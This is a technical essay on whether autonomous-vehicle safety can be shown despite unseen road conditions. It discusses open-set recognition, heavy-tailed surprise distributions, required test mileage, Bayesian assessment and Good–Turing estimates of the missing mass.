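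Open-space risk is a mathematical version of the premise that data do not justify conclusions about conditions they do not cover. It measures volume and ignores how often inputs fall in a region and how much harm an error there would do, so it does not measure danger. A large region that no real image enters adds more to it than a small one that a car encounters every day. Scheirer and colleagues note that other definitions could include the probabilities of the unknown classes, but that these would need further assumptions because the probabilities are also unknown. The radius r also has to be chosen, much like how finely to divide condition types.

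Bendale and Boult prove that designers can reduce open-space risk to zero in systems whose scores for a class fall off suitably with distance from the known examples. If such a system answers "unknown" whenever the score is below a certain threshold, no open space gets a label. But they warn that at this threshold the system may have little or no ability to generalise. It could then reject many ordinary inputs that it would otherwise have handled correctly.

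Softmax can assign a high probability to a class even when the input is far from every known class. In the version that Bendale and Boult examine, the probability of a class is proportional to exp(−d/2), where d is the input's distance from the average of that class. With two classes, an input at distances 1 and 2 gets a probability of about 62% for the nearer class. An input at distances 100 and 110 gets more than 99%, although it resembles neither class. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers would therefore reject the first input before the second. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* summarizes this as "uncertain is not unknown", a problem that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have to deal with.

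Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are those the system is supposed to recognise. If a system trains on 10 classes, has to recognise those 10, and meets 90 classes in testing, the openness is about 55%. Researchers can calculate this for an experiment because they choose the test. For a public road, nobody knows the number of testing classes. The measure therefore needs the very figure that the open-world argument says is missing, and its authors expect openness to approach 100% for almost any unconstrained real-world problem.

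Bendale and Boult extended open-set recognition to systems that keep learning, and called the result open-world recognition. The system marks unfamiliar inputs as unknown, people label them, and the system adds the new classes to those it already recognises without retraining from scratch. This restores some of default reasoning's ability to revise a conclusion when new facts arrive, since the system can learn to recognise an object it previously could not name. But it can do so only after encountering the object and marking it as unknown. A car using such a system may first encounter the object in traffic, and the definition of open-world recognition puts no limit on how many more new classes will follow.

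## How much risk can very rare conditions add up to?

A list of new conditions could go on forever without adding much risk. Suppose the most common kind of surprise on the road accounts for half of all surprises, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on forever. A team that has dealt with the ten most common kinds has covered 99.9% of surprises, although infinitely many kinds remain. The danger from the missing conditions depends on how slowly their frequencies fall. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very many individually rare conditions have a total probability too large to ignore.

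Severity matters as well as frequency. Koopman imagines someone trying to learn what the American lottery Powerball pays out by studying a million tickets. The odds of winning the jackpot are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample has only a 0.3% chance of containing a winner. Yet a jackpot of $292 million would add a dollar to the average value of a ticket. Severe crashes are also rare, but they bring a large loss instead of a large gain. Koopman estimates that the chance of dying in a crash while driving a mile is about the same as the chance of winning the jackpot with three tickets.

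### The limit of drive, fail and fix

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) shows how test-driving a car and fixing the cause of each failure could stop working as a way to deal with surprises. He compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles on average. A billion test miles would therefore produce about 1,000 surprises in either world, but one world has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000.

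If all N kinds are equally common, each turns up once every N million miles. With 100 kinds, that is once every 100 million miles, so the makers see each kind about ten times. With 100,000 kinds, it is once every 100 billion miles, so they see each kind 0.01 times on average.

If surprises arrive independently, the chance of missing a particular kind is e^(−m), where m is its expected number of sightings. For m = 10 this is about 1 in 22,000, so the makers will almost certainly see all 100 kinds. For m = 0.01 it is 99%, so they see about 995 of the 100,000 kinds and miss 99,005. Suppose they then fix every kind they have seen, perfectly. The rest still cause

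99,005 / 100 billion = 0.99 surprises per million miles,

or one every 1.01 million miles. A billion miles of testing and nearly a thousand successful fixes have lengthened the interval between surprises by 1%. To halve the rate, the makers would have to find half the kinds, which would take about 69 billion miles (100 billion × ln 2). That is some 230 times the distance Waymo had driven by October 2026.

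The example assumes that fixes always work, which isn't true on real roads, and that each one handles a single kind of surprise. If each fix also handled 999 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds would behave like 100 groups, and a billion miles would be enough to find them all. How heavy the tail is for a particular car therefore depends partly on how far its makers' fixes generalise. In a blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman agrees that inferring whole classes of unusual situations from observed ones will help, but he thinks a heavy tail could still make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

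### How many safe miles are enough?

A manufacturer might try to avoid counting kinds of surprise altogether and measure the total risk by driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far it would have to drive. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let F be the car's probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. If miles are independent, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below F, the manufacturer has to drive until a car with rate F would have had at most a 1 − C chance of getting that far:

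(1 − F)^n = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and dividing that by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the least demanding case, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, and at the human rate those would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The distances are much shorter for commoner events:

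| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

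The formula does not depend on how many kinds of surprise exist. If the test miles are representative of future driving, 275 million miles without a death put an upper bound on the total risk from all conditions, including those nobody has thought of. A manufacturer could therefore, in principle, show that a car is acceptably safe without showing that its training data are complete.

Driving enough miles is difficult. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes Derek Jones, who calls the figure of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles "just silly". Jones points out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year at the speed assumed in that figure, would cover the distance in 14 years. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting a vehicle operate on a large scale in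 the first place. A regulator making that decision can't wait for evidence from a fleet it has not yet allowed.

### Why a software update casts doubt on the miles

The calculation also assumes that F stays the same throughout the test. An update can change how the car behaves in any situation, so the old version's safe driving record does not by itself show that the new version is safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires testing to use the same software version that the reliability claim covers. Chambers says that changing even one line of code or one network parameter invalidates any claim based on operating hours. This seems too strict when a change can be shown not to affect driving, but that is hard to show for a retrained neural network.

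Fixing failures thus makes it harder to accumulate evidence about any one version of the car. In Koopman's world of 100,000 kinds, makers who updated the car after every surprise would drive each version for about a million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's method, they would need to drive a single version 275 million miles to show that it matches the human death rate. Waymo has driven 300 million miles in total, but not all with one unchanging system.

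*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) uses the trend across versions to forecast reliability. It fits eight statistical models of improving reliability to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which included 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over. Its best estimate is that, by the end of that period, the car would typically go 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. The paper recommends such forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety. The latest update might have greatly increased the failure rate, and a model fitted to earlier failures would not reflect this until the car failed again.

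### What earlier evidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's formula ignores anything known about the car before the test. In practice, no company would put a car on the road without first doing simulations, design reviews and other checks. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take this earlier evidence into account.

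Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Assessors rarely know enough to justify a full distribution, and when failures are very rare, its arbitrary details can determine the answer. The conservative method needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers". It then uses the distribution that gives the least confidence after the test, among all those that fit this belief.

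For a test without deaths, the worst case is easy to describe. Let p be the highest acceptable death rate per mile, ε the stricter rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ the prior confidence that they achieved it. The worst distribution puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε. It puts the rest just above p, where the rate is unacceptable but safe miles do least to rule it out. The odds in favour of the car then start at θ/(1 − θ) and grow with safe driving by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n). Reaching 95% confidence means reaching odds of 19 to 1, so

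n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

When p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it, the requirement is 476 million miles at 10% prior confidence, 273 million at 50% (almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million), and 69 million at 90%. At 95% it is zero, because the assessor already has the required confidence before the car is driven.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor can justify the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the learned driving system with a simpler one that engineers can verify by conventional methods and that can, for instance, bring the car to a safe stop. The earlier paper says that finding grounds for strong enough prior beliefs "remains an unsolved problem". The open-world argument is one reason why. Koopman points out in his slides that simulation and closed-course testing cover only "things you have thought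 of", so they are weak grounds for confidence about everything else.

The method can also require far more miles than the classical one when people die in testing. Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim a death rate 20% below human drivers', and 43 people have died in its tests. If it started out 90% confident that its car was 100 times safer than human drivers, it would need 79 billion miles to support the claim, compared with 5 billion by the classical method. So many deaths would be strong evidence against the prior belief that had reduced the required mileage.

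For software updates, the assessor adds a second belief about how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million safe miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million for the original car because the strong prior belief was about the old version and applies only partly to the new one.

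Changes in driving conditions cause a similar loss. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In its numerical example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous can count a thousand failure-free winter scenarios as only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper keeps the software fixed and leaves the combination of new software and new conditions to future work.

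How the company records failures can also matter. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor whose logs record its errors but not whether each was a false alarm or a missed danger. They show that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when an assessor tries to interpret the logs conservatively.

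### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as to test for. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) use the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that almost all driving data contain very little information about dangerous events. They distinguish it from the "curse of dimensionality", in which each added factor multiplies the possible situations, and from the "long-tail challenge", the seemingly endless supply of improbable dangerous scenarios. The curse of rarity would exist even if there were only one kind of danger.

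The rarity of dangerous events affects training through the gradient, the average over many examples that determines how the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the examples, such as crashes and near misses, contain information about how to avoid crashes. The others contribute nothing on average, but each adds random noise. Liu and Feng prove that the gradient's variance is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the algorithm set the uninformative examples' contributions to zero. If one example in a million is informative, the algorithm needs at least a million times as many examples for the same precision. The proof assumes that individual contributions are typically as large in ordinary driving as in dangerous moments, an assumption they consider most realistic early in training.

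They conclude that the long-tail challenge arises when rarity and high dimensionality occur together. The published version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), comes closer to this combined problem by defining the curse as the rarity of safety-critical events "in high-dimensional variable spaces".

Rarity and a heavy tail call for different remedies. In Koopman's world of 100 kinds of surprise, each is rare enough to be hard to learn from, but once engineers have seen one, they can stage or simulate it thousands of times. Liu and Feng's first proposal, to train only on the critical events, is similar. With 100,000 kinds, engineers can stage or simulate the 995 they have seen, but this helps with the rest only if the training generalises.

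Liu and Feng also describe a "dilemma zone", in which cars are not yet safe enough to deploy widely but developers need wide deployment to collect the data that would make them safer. Developers could instead collect data from human drivers, who drive about 3 trillion miles a year in the United States and have about 6 million crashes. A kind of surprise that occurs once in 100 billion miles would happen to them about 30 times a year. However, most of their cars would need suitable cameras, and someone would have to find the relevant moments in the recordings. A situation that challenges a human driver may also differ from one that confuses an automated car.

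### Are surprises on real roads heavy-tailed?

Koopman's example shows what would follow if driving had a heavy tail, but it isn't evidence that driving has one. He put a question mark in the title of his slide on the subject, "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". He is more confident in his 2026 essay, where he expects edge cases in an open world to be heavy-tailed and is tentative only about whether the tail is too heavy for companies to catch enough rare events. He cites his own 2018 paper for the heavy tail, not fleet data.

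Others state it outright without having measured it. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which turns dashcam videos into driving simulations, states that scenarios within a fixed ODD are heavy-tailed, so each extra hour of fleet driving yields mostly common ones. But extra hours would yield mostly common scenarios under almost any distribution in which some scenarios are much more common than others. The paper also uses roadworks as its representative long-tail problem, though it notes that they are frequent in routine driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that adding data, computing power and model size is too slow a way to reach very low error rates on rare, dangerous scenarios. They wrote the article for the driving-technology company Mobileye, and it presents the company's own tool for finding such scenarios.

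*WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a Waymo dataset of difficult driving scenes, comes closest to a fleet measurement. An automated search found that 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving it covered, met the criteria for long-tail scenarios. Manual review kept about 30% of these, leaving 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,300. Human drivers in the United States average one death per 92 million miles, so most of these scenes are probably far more common than the conditions that matter most for fatal crashes. The percentage also doesn't show how many kinds of scene there are, or whether new kinds keep appearing.

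Falling failure rates don't show how much risk rare conditions add up to either. Even with a heavy tail of rare problems, a company would improve quickly at first by fixing the common ones, and progress would slow only once rare problems caused most of the remaining failures. Waymo's early disengagement record is consistent with that pattern, but also with a company working through a short list of problems.

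A better test would be to count how often surprises repeat. If the makers in Koopman's example waited until the end of their billion miles before fixing anything, about 900 of the 1,000 surprises would be repeats in the world with 100 kinds of surprise, but only about 5 in the world with 100,000. A robotaxi company could make a similar count from its own logs, but no large fleet seems to have a public one. The company would first have to decide what makes two surprises the same. If it treated every detail as a difference, no surprise would ever repeat, and any road would appear to have a heavy tail.

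## Can the share of unseen conditions be estimated from the data?

If the surprising conditions in a driving log rarely repeat, the log has probably missed many other kinds. Statisticians can use how often conditions repeat to estimate the total probability of the missing kinds, which they call the missing mass.

Suppose a fleet logs n segments of driving, each a mile long, and engineers assign every segment to one condition type. If p(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen segment has type x, the missing mass is

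Mₙ = Σ p(x), summed over all types x that do not occur in the log.

The share of unseen conditions is the probability that the next segment will have a type that is not in the log. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, point out that this is an unusual quantity to estimate because it depends both on unknown probabilities and on which segments the fleet happened to log.

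### The Good–Turing estimate

Engineers cannot look at the next segment in advance, but they can treat one they already have as if it were the next. They set one segment aside and check whether its type occurs among the other n − 1. If it doesn't, the segment would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. They repeat this for every segment and work out what fraction would have been surprises. A segment passes this test exactly when its type occurs once in the whole log, so the fraction is

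Gₙ = f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate. In an example from Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, someone has seen zebras six times, elephants three times and a lion once. The estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is one in ten.

The estimate is right on average, apart from a tiny bias. A type with probability p(x) occurs exactly once in n segments with probability n p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

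E[Gₙ] = Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹ = E[Mₙ₋₁].

The second equality holds because p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹ is also the probability that type x is absent from n − 1 segments and then appears in the next one. So the average estimate equals the average missing mass of a log one segment shorter, which differs from that of the full log by at most 1/n.

Alan Turing devised the method while breaking the Enigma code during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to Chang and colleagues, Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details and had to find another.

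The formula's main attraction is that it can be used without knowing the number of kinds. In Koopman's imaginary world with 100 kinds of surprise, most logs of 1,000 surprises would contain no kind that occurred exactly once, so the estimated missing mass would be zero. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the makers would correctly estimate that 99% of future surprises will be of new kinds. They could have learned from the log, before fixing anything, that their fixes would barely help.

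### How precise is the estimate?

If 500 condition types occur exactly once in a log of a million one-mile segments, the estimated missing mass is 500 in a million, or 0.05%. This means that about one new mile in 2,000 would have a condition type that isn't in the log.

The margin of error depends on how much the engineers are willing to assume. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the same count to facts that occur once in a language model's training data, holds for any distribution of types. With probability at least 1 − δ,

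|Mₙ − f₁/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/n).

For a million segments and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.51 percentage points, ten times the estimate. The bound guarantees only that the missing mass is between zero and 0.56%.

A better formula could not remove all of this width. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is about 0.61/n for the worst-case distribution, and that every estimator has an error of at least 0.25/n for some distribution. With a million segments, even the best estimator therefore has a typical error of at least 0.05 percentage points in its worst case. But these worst cases look nothing like this log. The paper's worst case for Good–Turing has slightly more types than segments, all equally common, and a log of a million segments drawn from it would contain over 400,000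 types seen once.

Engineers can do better by using more of what the log contains. Maurer proposes going through the log in order and counting how many of the last m segments had a type that had not occurred before. If this fraction is T, then with probability at least 1 − δ the missing mass is at most

2T + 4(e − 2) ln(1/δ) / m.

Suppose 330 of the last 500,000 segments introduced a new type. The missing mass is then at most 0.134% with 95% confidence, and this bound holds for any distribution.

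Chang and colleagues compare intervals that are narrower still but only approximately valid. The main one uses the normal distribution and also f₂, the number of types seen exactly twice:

f₁/n ± 1.96 √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n.

If 200 types occur twice, this gives 0.044% to 0.056%. The approximation is poor when few types are rare. If no type occurs once or twice, the interval shrinks to exactly zero, which does not prove completeness. A Poisson interval is safer for such logs, and it runs from zero to 3.7/n if no type occurs exactly once. Using the normal interval when √(f₁ + 2f₂) is at least 2, and the Poisson interval otherwise, worked well in simulations with 5,000 samples for each setting.

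All these figures are far larger than the rate of fatal crashes. A missing mass of 0.05% is about 46,000 times the human death rate per mile that Kalra and Paddock used. If a car drove perfectly in every condition in the log, it would match human drivers as long as no more than one in 46,000 encounters with a missing condition killed someone. The log contains no evidence about how often such encounters would be fatal. Shrinking the distribution-free margin to the human death rate would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ miles, roughly the distance that everyone in the United States together would drive in 70,000 years.

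Engineers could instead count only hazardous condition types. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a version of the estimate in which f₁ counts only members of a chosen subset of "interesting" items. Even if no hazardous type occurred exactly once, the Poisson limit of 3.7/n would fall to the human death rate only after 338 million miles. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and most of the difference arises because theirs is a one-sided limit. So estimating the missing mass does not avoid the need for extensive test-driving. It is more useful for finding out early that a dataset is far from complete.

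### Why no estimator is accurate for every distribution

An error of half a percentage point hardly matters if the missing mass is 20%, but it makes the estimate useless if the missing mass is 0.001%. Engineers would therefore like a guarantee of relative accuracy, such as an estimate within 10% of the true value, however small that value is. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator can offer such a guarantee for every distribution, even with unlimited data. For each estimator there is a distribution on which its relative error exceeds a fixed amount, with at least a fixed probability, at infinitely many sample sizes.

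The proof constructs two worlds that can produce the same log but have different missing masses:

1. Start with types whose probabilities keep halving: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Split each one after the first into a pair of types, one with a quarter of its probability and the other with three quarters.
2. Pick one pair and call its total probability q. In world A, the first member of the pair has q/4 and the second has 3q/4. In world B it is the other way round. All earlier pairs are the same in both worlds.
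3. Suppose the log contains every type up to and including the first member of this pair, and nothing beyond it. The later pairs have a total probability of q, because the probabilities keep halving. The missing mass is therefore 3q/4 + q = 7q/4 in world A, and q/4 + q = 5q/4 in world B.
4. An estimator has only the log to work with, so it gives the same answer in both worlds. The true values are in the ratio 7:5, so any answer is wrong by at least a sixth in one of them.

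The number of times the first member occurs cannot reliably distinguish the worlds at the sample sizes in the proof. It averages only 0.8 in world A and 2.4 in world B, so the same count easily arises in both. Mossel and Ohannessian show that the chance of getting such an ambiguous log does not fall towards zero as the logs get longer. An adversary who knows the estimator can therefore go from pair to pair, each time choosing the arrangement the estimator gets wrong, and build a single distribution on which it never stops failing.

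The proof guarantees only small failures, with at least a one-in-10,000 chance of a relative error above one part in 10,000, although no serious effort went into improving these numbers. The two missing masses are also small, at roughly 6/n and 4/n. The theorem is therefore consistent with the additive bounds, and it doesn't show that estimates are usually poor. It does show that anyone who claims a certain relative accuracy must assume something about the distribution.

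One sufficient assumption is a heavier tail. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, found that the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the missing mass approaches one if the expected number of types seen once grows without limit as the log grows. Heavy-tailed distributions and some lighter ones meet this condition, but distributions whose probabilities keep halving do not. The condition matters because the interval narrows, relative to the estimate, as more types are seen once. With 500 such types, the normal interval extends about 12% either side of the estimate. With only three, the Poisson interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 in a million, a fourteenfold range. So if driving has the heavy tail that Koopman expects, companies are well placed to measure how much they are missing.

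There is no general way to predict how soon the missing mass will become small unless the number of types is limited. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) shows that if a complete list of K types exists, the expected missing mass after n segments is at most K/(en), whatever the types' frequencies. For 10,000 types and a million segments, that is 0.37%. If the number of types is unlimited, then for any target that falls towards zero, however slowly, there is a distribution whose expected missing mass always stays above it.

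Estimating the unseen share is hard partly because engineers use the same log to define what they have seen and to estimate what they haven't. A team can avoid this by freezing its training set, logging new miles at random, and counting how many contain a type of condition that the training set lacks. Because this is ordinary sampling, the relative error shrinks as that count rises. The method also works if engineers have deliberately added rare scenes to the training set, whereas the Good–Turing formula needs the training set to be a random sample. But once the team adds the new miles to the training set, the unseen share changes and the team has to measure it again.

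### The estimate depends on how types are drawn

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require a list of types, but it depends on the rule for deciding whether two segments are the same type. The estimate is zero if the rule ignores every difference, and 100% if the rule counts any difference as a new type.

Between these extremes, small changes to the rule can noticeably change the estimate. Suppose the engineers in the example add a label for whether the road is wet, and each segment is equally likely to be wet or dry. The 500 types that occurred once still occur once. About half of the 200 types that occurred twice split into one wet segment and one dry one, adding another 200 types seen once. The estimate rises from 0.05% to at least 0.07%, although the recordings are the same. Berend and Kontorovich use the same kind of splitting to prove that repeatedly dividing every type into two equally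 likely halves makes the expected missing mass for a log of fixed length approach 100%.

Maurer uses distances instead of types. The missing mass is the probability that the next observation lies further than a chosen radius r from everything in the sample. The estimate is the fraction of sampled observations that have no neighbour within r. This suits images or sensor readings, which do not fall naturally into types, but someone has to choose the radius and the way of measuring distance. Two pictures of a person holding a stop sign may be very close by most measures, even if one sign is portable and the other is fixed in the ground.

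The best rule for safety would separate two situations whenever the car should treat them differently. Nobody knows how to write that rule in full, so the estimate misses any differences that the engineers' labels leave out. If they haven't thought of a factor, such as whether a sign's pole is fixed, it produces no types seen once, however far the fleet drives. A new object is easier to account for, provided someone notices it and gives it its own label.

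The estimate also doesn't show whether the missing probability belongs to many extremely rare types or a single fairly common one, as Colombi and colleagues observe. For a million segments and 95 trillion possible types, their limit on the probability of the most common missing type is about 35 in a million. This implies that a missing probability of 0.05% is divided among at least 15 types. It could also be divided among a million types, in which case another million segments would reveal only about 500 of them.

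### Blind-spot mass

A single example of a condition may not be enough for a model to learn from. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, a paper from April 2026, therefore extend the missing mass to types with fewer than τ examples:

Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over all types x with N(x) < τ,

where N(x) is the number of examples of type x in the data and P(x) is its probability in use. When τ = 1, this is the missing mass. In a risk-weighted version, each term also contains a weight w(x) for how much harm a mistake would do, so that in a fall detector, for instance, falls count for more than walking.

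Pal and colleagues applied the measure to two small datasets, one of 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and one of the main diagnoses for 275 hospital admissions. They report that in both datasets, about 95% of the probability belongs to types with fewer than five examples. They conclude that such poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

The 95% figure depends heavily on how the paper divides the data into types. The wrist recordings cover 12 activities, with an average of 140 recordings each, and the five activities whose counts the paper lists all have more than 120. If each activity were one type, these five would be far above the threshold of five examples. The paper reaches 95% by also dividing the recordings finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement, which must produce at least about 400 types. On a public dataset, the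 paper shows the blind-spot mass rising as it refines 14 types into 44 and then 78. The hospital figure is what one would expect from spreading 275 patients over a diagnostic code with thousands of entries. Other divisions of the same data would have given different percentages, so the agreement between the two datasets is weak evidence of a general law.

The paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method but computes the results using the observed frequency N(x)/n in place of P(x). This gives every unseen type a probability of zero, so for τ = 1 the answer is zero whatever the data. The substitution matters much less for τ = 5. For types seen exactly r times, Chang and colleagues give Turing's estimator as (r + 1)fᵣ₊₁/n. Summing this for r = 0 to 4 gives the share of recordings whose type occurs at most five times, while the paper's calculation gives the slightly lower share whose type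 occurs at most four times. A proper Good–Turing calculation would therefore have put the figure between 95% and 100%.

A high blind-spot mass does not mean that the model fails on 95% of inputs. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered types + B × accuracy on thinly covered types.

This is true of any model, but it limits overall accuracy only if the model does badly on the types with few training examples. A model that has learned to recognise walking may well recognise it at a sensor angle that appears only twice in the training data.

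### Independent samples, a stable world and correct labels

The Good–Turing estimate treats the segments as independent random draws, but segments from real driving are not independent. A car that drives into a hailstorm may log 40 segments of hail in a row. Hail then counts as a type seen 40 times, although the fleet has met only one hailstorm, so the estimate is too low. *Blind-Spot Mass* has a similar problem because it cuts its public dataset into five-second windows that start every two and a half seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data.

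Counting trips instead of segments reduces the problem. Suppose the million segments come from 10,000 trips of 100 miles each, and that besides the 500 types seen in only one segment, another 1,500 occur in several segments of a single trip. The leave-one-out argument then gives an expected 2,000/10,000 new types on the next trip, or about one every five trips. The estimate of 0.05% per segment implies only one every 20 trips. Even trips are not fully independent, since many cars may drive through the same storm.

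Chang and colleagues found a failure of this sort in a test on tweets, with words standing in for condition types. They randomly split the tweets of the singer Ariana Grande and the television host Jimmy Fallon into two parts, used one part to estimate how often new words would occur, and checked the result against the other. Their intervals mostly worked for words seen once or a few times before. But the second part contained more words absent from the first than the intervals predicted, perhaps because some topics and people are popular only briefly.

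The method also assumes that the world stays the same. The missing mass applies only to the next segment from the same roads in the same period. If the fleet moves to another city or a new kind of scooter goes on sale, an estimate from the old log may be far too low, and no one could tell this from that log alone.

Finally, the estimate is sensitive to wrong labels because it depends entirely on the rarest types. If labellers make one mistake in every 10,000 segments, and each mistake creates a unique combination, a million segments will contain 100 false types seen once. These would account for a fifth of the estimated missing mass in the example. Colombi and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics, where copying errors in the laboratory can produce large numbers of false species. They report that limits on the frequency of the most common missing type stay reliable under such contamination,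 while rules based on estimated coverage may stop the sampling too early or require far more of it.

Automatic labelling can cause the opposite error. If a detector labels every electric-scooter rider as a pedestrian, the log will contain no new type, however many scooters the cars pass. A company that labels its logs with the network it wants to check could therefore underestimate the share of unseen conditions because the network fails to recognise new things.

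### Uses in software testing and on driving data

The method has an established use in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", treats each input as a sighting and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the probability that the next input will trigger a behaviour not yet seen. If the tests have found no errors yet, the first error would be a new species, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this the residual risk and describes how to extrapolate it to a larger number of tests.

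Fuzzing suits the method better than driving does. The testing tool can identify species automatically, for instance by recording which parts of the program an input reaches. It also draws every input from the same source and can easily generate millions of them. But the estimate applies to inputs the tool would generate, which may be quite unlike those that users enter. A log of ordinary driving at least samples the conditions that cars meet on the road.

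No robotaxi company seems to have published a Good–Turing estimate for its fleet. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a related approach to look for conditions missing from the labels. It starts with a probabilistic model of how known conditions affect a sensor, then uses statistical tests to find recorded scenes that the model doesn't explain. Experts examine those scenes for missing conditions, add them to the model, and run the tests again. The paper demonstrates the tests on real data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The method can reveal a factor that nobody had thought to label, as long as that factor affects what the sensor records, but it doesn't estimate how much is still missing.

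## Must a learned system have seen a condition to handle it?

A car's cameras almost never record the same image twice, so nearly every input to a driving network is absent from its training data. The network can therefore handle some things it has not seen. The third step of the open-world argument makes the separate claim that the data give no grounds for predicting how the system will behave under a type of condition they do not cover. Learning theory, the mathematics of when results on a sample carry over to new cases, shows how far that claim holds.

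### What a finite sample can guarantee

Suppose engineers test a finished pedestrian detector on n images that they did not use in training. They drew the images independently from the same distribution as the ones the detector will meet in use. If the detector is wrong on a share R̂ of the test images, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate R satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

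With a million test images, 1% of them wrong and δ = 5%, the second term is 0.12 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 1.12% with 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of possible images, so a finite sample can bound the average error over infinitely many possible inputs.

*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that this guarantee does not automatically hold if engineers use the same sample to fit and evaluate the detector. The best of many candidates may have done well on that sample by luck. For M candidates fixed in advance, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), and *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) attributes the extra logarithm to having to learn which candidate is best. Choosing among 1,000 detectors raises the margin in the example from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage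 points.

Training chooses among far more candidates than that. A network with 10 million adjustable 32-bit numbers has 2^320,000,000 possible settings, so the margin would be uselessly wide, at more than 1,000 percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the formula as a form of Occam's razor: a model that takes far fewer bits to describe than the number of examples it fits is unlikely to have memorised arbitrary labels. A large network may still work well on new images, but this formula cannot show that without a fresh test set.

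### Why the average says little about a rare condition

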